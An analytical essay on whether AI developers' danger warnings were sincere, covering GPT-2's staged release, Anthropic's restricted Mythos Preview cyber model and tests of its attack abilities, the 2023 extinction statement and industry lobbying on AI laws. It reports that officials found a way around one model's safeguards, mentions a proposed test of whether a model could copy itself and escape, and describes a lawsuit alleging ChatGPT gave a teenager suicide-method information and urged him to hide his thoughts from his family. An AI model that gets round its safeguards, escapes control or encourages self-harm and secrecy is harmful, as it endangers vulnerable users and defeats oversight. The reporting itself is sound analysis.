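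Many researchers immediately suspected a publicity stunt. Howard's (2019) *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* reported the next day that the reaction from academics who study language processing was mostly negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. Packt Hub collected similar tweets. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce, and pointed out that other groups were doing similar research. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the work was good, withholding it made it look better while preventing replication, and the company got to talk about saving the world. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing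 that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps, and its finances changed considerably between the first and the last.

| Date in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | OpenAI withholds the full model |
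| March | None | OpenAI announces a subsidiary that can take investors' money |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI starts sharing the larger versions with research partners |
| 22 July | None | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment in OpenAI |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI says more than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI reports no strong evidence of misuse |

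OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them. Synced (2019) reported the final step of the release on the day it happened.

Outside researchers studied the larger versions before the public could use them. In a Cornell University study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that they could write propaganda for each. A team at the University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and one at the University of Texas studied whether software could recognise its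 writing.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in a hundred was written by a machine, only about one in six flagged texts would be machine-written.

OpenAI's reasons for releasing each version were not entirely consistent. In the August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, it wrote that the research on persuasion had made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it was more willing to release the full model because readers found its output only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. The 355-million version had scored 6.07, so most of the measured gain in credibility came with the version OpenAI had already released in August.

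Delaying release could keep the technology from wrongdoers only until someone else published an equivalent. By August other groups had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, covers replications at Brown University and the Technical University of Munich. In August OpenAI could still say that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. OpenAI also had some success in changing how its field published, since a team at the start-up Hugging Face and another at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

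OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found people discussing its use for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company conceded that it could not know about every threat, and its search covered only the months before anyone could download the full model. Even so, the lack of known misuse suggests that OpenAI overestimated how useful a model of this quality would be to wrongdoers. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was sincere, since the company had admitted from the start that it was unsure.

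OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary came one month after the warning and Microsoft's $1 billion investment came five months after it, which gives sceptics some support. The attention probably did not hurt OpenAI with investors. But an investor spending that much can examine the technology for itself, and the 2018 Charter and Sutskever's 2016 email show that OpenAI was already reluctant to publish before Microsoft invested. OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models, so withholding GPT-2 lost it no sales and is weak evidence of how strongly its staff believed in the danger.

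### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos that posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Investors evidently took the report seriously, but selling those shares does not show that they would pay more for Anthropic's.

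In its official announcement on 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

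Anthropic's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release" either. The company wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted customers to use models of the same class, once safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs. Its claim about the danger was still much firmer than OpenAI's in 2019. OpenAI thought that people might misuse its model, while Anthropic said that its model had already found the flaws and built attacks on some of them.

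Anthropic worried more about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks that exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, gives the model's cyber skills as the main reason for restricting it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks concerned them most in Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos preview* (2026), a post for security specialists, told defenders that models already on sale were "extremely competent" at finding flaws but much less effective at exploiting them.

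### Who got access, and when

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model defensively. They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

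On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It wrote that general access would require "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

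A week later Anthropic released a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The personal website mythos.one dates the launch to 9 June and says the model passed high-risk requests to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which lifted those safeguards in some areas. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for more than a week. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing them before the launch. On 2 June Anthropic may have meant that it lacked safeguards precise enough to allow legitimate security work, since many users complained that Fable 5's were too broad. But the 2 June post would not have led readers to expect a public release within days.

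On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same. This is consistent with what Anthropic said in April, because the objection was about that demonstration, not everything Mythos could do. But the company's emphasis changed with its interests. After stressing how exceptional its model was to explain its own restriction, it stressed that the disputed abilities were ordinary when the government imposed one.

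By 6 October Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and was moving Glasswing's members into one of those levels.

### How the claims held up in outside tests

The most informative test came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.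 It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

Anthropic's own tests produced similar results. On CyberGym, which measures how well models exploit real software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

AISI's testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, and would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

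In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models confidently. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. But the results show that, about a month after Anthropic announced the restriction, it was no longer the only company whose model could complete the attack.

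Other researchers asked whether anyone needed Mythos to find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the faulty section of code from FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight found the flaw. Only one fully explained the harder OpenBSD flaw, and another partly explained it.

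Fort's task was much easier than the one Anthropic set for Mythos. He had isolated the relevant code and explained its context, and his question about OpenBSD hinted at where the problem was. He later showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time, so programmers relying on them would waste a lot of time on false alarms. Fort acknowledges that his experiments do not show small models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. He argues that a well-designed system around a cheap model can do the searching and checking. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he adds that AISLE found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. Mythos had missed some flaws, then, but this does not show whether AISLE would have found the ones Mythos caught.

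Tests that gave the models less help produced mixed results. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, asked several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for problems in the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. None found either flaw. Vidoc Security had more success with an open-source coding tool. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how far the testers narrow the search before the model starts.

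All of these experiments mainly tested whether models could find flaws, which Anthropic had said older models already did well. They cast doubt on the more excited coverage of Mythos but provide little evidence against Anthropic's stated reason for restricting it. Tests of building attacks support that reason better. ExploitBench asks models to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so for one or two. The Decoder also reports that the security-testing company XBOW confirmed Mythos's strength in analysing source code.

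Programmers who used Mythos on their own software got very different results. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. A Mythos scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found one low-severity flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". But other AI tools had already searched curl for flaws, so there may have been little left to find.

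### Why Anthropic restricted access

A cautious developer would first give the model to organisations whose software many people depend on, let them repair flaws, and release its abilities widely only behind safeguards. Anthropic mostly did this. The first partners make operating systems, browsers and network equipment, and many in the June group provide essential services. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that irritated paying customers. Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the restriction "necessary" in a launch-day blog post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. The speed of the public release fits caution less well. On 2 June Anthropic still described checking and repairing flaws as the bottleneck, and it launched Fable 5 a week later.

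A company seeking publicity would make a conspicuous announcement, and Olson mentions that Anthropic produced a slick video. It would also be tempted to exaggerate. If Anthropic had exaggerated, independent testers should have found an ordinary model, and AISI did not. This is evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, but a company can also advertise with a true claim, and Olson notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The June directive shows how badly such a campaign could backfire, because a product with hundreds of millions of users came off the market three days after launch over the government's security concerns. The government's letter gave no details, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's own warnings contributed.

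According to The Decoder, the Financial Times cited several unnamed people as saying that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. A shortage would explain the small number of users, the high price (several times that of Opus 4.6, by Fort's account) and the wider release once capacity grew. It would not explain why Anthropic made new partners meet security requirements, or why Fable 5 diverts risky requests specifically. Anthropic may have been both short of capacity and worried about the model's dangers. But if it could not have served the public in April anyway, it gave up little by holding the model back, so the restriction is weak evidence of what its executives believed.

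Anthropic may also have been rewarding favoured customers. If so, access should have gone to its business allies, and much of it did. Amazon and Google were investors in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell its models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained a head start over security companies outside the programme. But Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic in AI, and the volunteers who maintain free software will never be large customers. Companies whose software is widely used also tend to be rich, so the list of partners doesn't show whether Anthropic was favouring its allies or choosing defenders sensibly.

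Caution explains more of the details than the alternatives do, especially how Anthropic treated cyber requests. Capacity probably affected the timing, and the company gained attention and commercial goodwill whatever its reasons were.

### What outsiders could check

In February 2019, outsiders could read OpenAI's paper, run a version of GPT-2 with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters, and judge samples that OpenAI had chosen. They could not test OpenAI's forecast that people would misuse the full model, and OpenAI did not say when the misuse would happen or how much there would be.

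Anthropic's central claim was about what its model had already done. It published details of some flaws that programmers had since repaired, which other specialists could examine. For many of the unrepaired flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written it by April, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the flaw. AISI also designed its own test and published the model's failures along with its successes. These publications come much closer to verifiable disclosure than anything OpenAI offered in its first GPT-2 post.

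However, outsiders depended more on the developer's permission in 2026 than in 2019. University researchers could rebuild GPT-2 within months. Very few organisations could afford to rebuild Mythos Preview, and AISI could test it only because Anthropic provided access. The total of 10,000 flaws rests on counts by Anthropic and its partners until the software's maintainers confirm each one. Anthropic's forecast of severe harm from unrestricted access is as hard to test as OpenAI's was, because there would be no attacks to count whether the restriction prevented them or was unnecessary.

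## The 2023 extinction statement and what its signatories asked of lawmakers

On 30 May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a warning even harder to test than the ones about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that the world should make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war.

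The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, hoped the statement would make it easier for experts to voice worries about severe risks from AI and see how many others shared them. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. The sentence gives no probability or date and proposes no policy, so signing it committed an executive to very little.

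### Who signed and who did not

Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are the most cited computer scientists in the world. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but according to the release, nobody from Meta's leadership did, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's view that the danger was far-fetched.

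Of the first 50 people on the Center's list, 21 gave a technology company as their affiliation. The other 29 include a congressman, a climate scientist, a former UN disarmament chief and many professors. But an affiliation doesn't fully describe someone's finances. Hinton had left Google only that month, and the list places Bill Gates at his private office rather than Microsoft, which he co-founded. The list starts with famous names, so company staff may make up a different share of all the signatories.

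Commercial interest cannot explain the whole statement, because too many signatories had no AI model to sell. But the professors' signatures do not explain why Altman or Amodei signed. Their companies' requests to lawmakers are better evidence of the two men's motives, because laws would cost the companies money.

### What Altman asked the Senate for

Two weeks before the statement appeared, Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above "a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also proposed that models pass specific safety tests before release, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and that independent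 experts audit the results.

His written evidence was a little softer. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, proposed "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold, along with testing before release and publication of the results. The choice matters a great deal because licensing would require a developer to get permission to operate, while registration might only require it to tell the government what it is doing.

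Altman did not say where the threshold should be. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, but not for "what these models are capable of today". GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, would therefore have needed no licence, so the strict rule he was asking for would not have burdened the company for the time being.

Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said that it might slow American companies down and let China get ahead, or impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted most of the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, leaving room for start-ups and for open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use and modify. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, agreed and said he also worried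 about regulatory capture, with rules that did little for safety but "keep out the little players".

Although Marcus is a frequent critic of the industry, he told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting near him. That is weak evidence, because a person's manner is easy to misread. Altman also said he held no equity in OpenAI. This removed the most direct financial motive for favouring the company, but a chief executive has many other reasons to want it to succeed.

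### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Five weeks after the hearing, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described documents about the EU's draft AI Act that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The draft put strict duties, including human oversight and traceability, on AI systems classed as "high risk".

Three OpenAI employees told Commission officials at a meeting in June 2022 that they worried the law would classify general-purpose systems as high risk. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, OpenAI argued, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included much of what OpenAI had requested.

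| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose AI as high risk by default | Drops the earlier wording and gives "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
| Scrap an amendment that would make AI high risk if people could mistake its output for human work | Leaves the amendment out |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exempts systems that merely assist human decisions |

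OpenAI also wanted permission to make quick safety updates to its systems without a lengthy official assessment first. A cautious developer might reasonably want the same permission.

We can't tell how much OpenAI influenced the outcome, because Microsoft and Google, which had far more experience in Brussels, had lobbied for similar changes. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the new category of foundation models.

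The dates also weaken the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote the white paper two months before it launched ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so the documents do not show it asking for opposite things at the same time. But in May 2023, the month of both the hearing and the extinction statement, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat.

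Someone who fears extinction could consistently want strict control of future systems and light rules for GPT-3, but so would a company that wanted to put off the cost of regulation. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now made a criticism that applies in either case, telling TIME that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety practices but refused when they proposed making those practices the legal minimum.

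### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which tested the companies more directly because it was about catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as well as modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million.

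Developers of such models would have had to write a safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included weapons capable of causing mass casualties, and cyberattacks on essential infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. From 2026 developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

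Anthropic first offered conditional support. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that Hank Dempsey, who handled state policy for the company, sent a list of proposed changes to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July. Anthropic wanted the state to drop most enforcement that came before any harm and instead deter companies by making them liable if poor precautions led to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials who prescribed them in detail might choose the wrong ones. That is a fair point about a young science, but liability is a poor deterrent for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for damage larger than its assets and nobody could sue it after an extinction.

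Wiener amended the bill substantially in August. He removed a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, dropped the penalty of perjury and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". The amendments also narrowed the state's powers to act before harm occurred. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version his company had suggested. Anthropic (2024) thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

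Amodei still thought the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse, and the deadlines for reporting incidents too short. He also objected to requiring cloud companies, which include Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google, to check their customers' identities. The developer most associated with warnings therefore wanted less outside scrutiny than the bill's sponsors did. This does not mean Amodei doubted the danger, which he told Newsom might include serious misuse in as little as one to three years.

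On the same day, OpenAI came out against the bill in a letter to Wiener. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security. OpenAI (2024) also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener slightly exaggerated, since Kwon objected to giving state agencies enforcement powers, but Kwon offered no argument against the safety duties themselves.

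OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had proposed a federal agency, though none of the three bills in Congress that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have created the licences Altman had described. The bills dealt with a government institute for AI safety, access to research resources, and education. Amodei told Newsom that he also saw a case for federal rules in theory, but feared that Congress would not act in time. Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement, and fifteen months later their companies disagreed about whether to accept the only binding law close to passing.

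| Developer | Signed the 2023 statement? | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, Altman and others | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Yes, Amodei and others | Wanted changes, then gave qualified support |
| Google | Yes, the head of DeepMind and others | Expressed concerns |
| Meta | None of its leaders | Expressed concerns |
| xAI | Yes, two co-founders | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill |

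ThePrint reports that Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Five companies are too few for statistics, but lawmakers could infer little from a signature on the statement about how a company would respond to an actual bill.

Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He thought this could give the public false confidence, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

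### What the companies did after the veto

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that staying ahead would require "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Two years earlier, his testimony had centred on safety rules and a licensing agency. The senators he addressed then were worried about ChatGPT, but by 2025 Congress was worried about China. He may have come to think the danger was smaller or the competition more urgent, or he may have seen that Washington no longer expected him to ask for a regulator. Both times he said what the senators were most ready to hear, so both appearances are weak evidence of what he thought.

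In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's rules. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and both companies welcomed it while asking for a single national standard.

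People in the industry also began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants national rules in place of state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

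These donations are better evidence than letters of what the donors want. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation doesn't establish OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's gift supports its claim that it wants regulation. But the sum was small for a company that raises billions, and a law written around practices Anthropic already follows would cost it less than it would cost its rivals.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. The request is consistent with its position since 2023, but how much a national law would burden the company depends on the details. It could add to what California and New York require, or override their laws with something weaker.

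### The regulatory capture argument

Critics who see the warnings as a bid for regulatory capture are relying on three premises:

1. Strict AI rules would burden smaller rivals more than the leading developers.
2. The leading developers know this.
3. They warn of catastrophe in order to get such rules.

Whether a law would hurt smaller rivals more depends on which companies it covers. Under SB 1047, a start-up that trained a model from scratch for $20 million would have had no duties. Amodei told Newsom that the bill would affect Anthropic and other large laboratories "while largely exempting smaller players". SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Opponents of SB 1047 replied that its threshold could later change to cover start-ups.

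Companies just above a threshold have a stronger complaint. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would add 5% to the cost of a newcomer's $100 million model but only 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion one. Open-source developers also objected to SB 1047's shutdown requirement, because nobody can shut down copies of a model that strangers have already downloaded. Wiener later narrowed the requirement.

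Altman's licensing proposal could do more to keep rivals out than either of the California bills. He wanted the threshold to depend on what a model can do, and developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach any given level of ability. A threshold that applied to only three or four companies at first would eventually apply to start-ups and universities, which Altman said he wanted to spare. A threshold based on training cost would not have this effect.

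In Europe, the large companies gained an advantage from weaker rules. Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that use AI for a high-risk purpose, and those businesses are often much smaller than the companies that build the models. SB 1047 instead put the burden on the builders.

The leading developers almost certainly understood this. Altman told the Senate, without prompting from Marcus, that a rule could be easy for OpenAI to follow but too burdensome for a smaller company. He presented this as a problem to avoid, though someone planning to exploit it might do the same.

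The claim about motive is the weakest part of the argument. If developers warned of catastrophe to get burdensome laws passed, they should have supported such laws when legislators proposed them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Google expressed concerns about it. Anthropic supported the bill only after Wiener had weakened it. Meta, whose leaders had not warned of extinction, took much the same position as OpenAI. Altman also called for regulation in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

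A sceptic can answer that the companies want only regulation that they help to write. Their warnings may help them get it, because lawmakers turn to worried experts for advice. After Altman described the licensing agency he was proposing, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. An industry that advises on the rules and suggests the regulators has considerable influence, even if no start-up is harmed.

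This version of the argument fits the companies' lobbying better. They have spent much more effort on softening binding rules than on imposing them on rivals, and softening rules for one's own benefit is also regulatory capture. But in this version the warnings play a much smaller part. A company that only wanted light regulation would do better to call its product safe, as Meta and Nvidia did, because telling senators about extinction makes them more likely to pass strict laws. The executives who warned took that risk, which counts modestly in favour of their sincerity.

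### Who checks the companies

Critics have a better case when they say developers want to choose who examines them. Altman asked for independent audits in 2023, and a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required them. Anthropic praised the bill for making every large developer adopt a safety protocol "whose details are up to them", but it worried that letting a state agency set binding requirements for auditors might distract them from the most important safety questions.

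Anthropic argued that AI companies were better placed than most to work out which precautions work. They probably are, since they have the models and most of the specialists. But a developer that writes its own protocol can pass an honest audit without being safe. If it promises to test whether its model can help with biological weapons and omits cyberattacks, the auditor can confirm that it kept its promise while the model remains dangerous. An auditor the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report may mean losing next year's contract.

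California legislators proposed two partial remedies in 2025. Under SB 813, the state would approve private organisations to certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. That would give developers a reason to seek certification, though they might look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, which could discourage dishonest auditing but would not specify which dangers an audit must cover. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors.

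### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics of the 2023 statement worried less about how regulation would affect competition and more that talk of extinction took attention away from harm AI was already doing. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about rogue AI from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies building it. Human Rights Watch was among those who wanted scientists to concentrate on known problems. If these critics are right, a company could benefit from warning about a distant catastrophe even if no law followed, because people would ask fewer questions about discrimination or false information in its current products.

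Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such warnings affect the public in this way. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. Some read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

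The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and left their concern about immediate harms as strong as before. This contradicts the distraction theory, which predicts that people who read about catastrophe would worry less about present harms than the other groups did. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems".

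The experiments had a large sample and a clear result, but they measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. The critics were also worried about journalists, research funders and legislators, who have limited time and money. A senator can be equally worried about two dangers and still hold a hearing on only one, and a survey of the public can't show whether that happens.

The evidence about legislators is mixed. Near the end of the 2023 hearing, Altman said he was glad the senators had spent most of their time on current risks. SB 1047, however, dealt almost entirely with catastrophes. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI suggested that states should work on hiring bias and deepfakes, so in that case a company that had warned about extinction was steering lawmakers back towards present harms.

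Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to rouse the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure for regulation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which have an interest in finding messages that move people. If they are right, a developer trying to rally voters behind regulation chose one of the less effective messages, and a developer trying to keep voters calm about its chatbots had more to fear from stories about their users.

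## Harm to chatbot users: what internal records show

A warning that a chatbot might harm a lonely or suicidal user puts off customers and invites lawsuits, and unlike a warning about extinction, it does not make the product sound powerful. Developers guided by commercial interest should therefore have been slower to mention this risk than more distant ones, whereas developers who warn out of candour should have raised both equally readily.

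Since 2024, families and state governments have sued OpenAI, Meta, Google and Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with invented characters. Some of what the companies knew has become public through those suits and the press.

### OpenAI and GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family. They blame his death on the design of GPT-4o, the model he was using, and on OpenAI's haste in releasing it.

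According to the Raines, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model on 14 May. The Raines say that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into one week, though their lawyers attribute the one-week figure only to "reports". They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Ilya Sutskever resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who led a safety team, left a few days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

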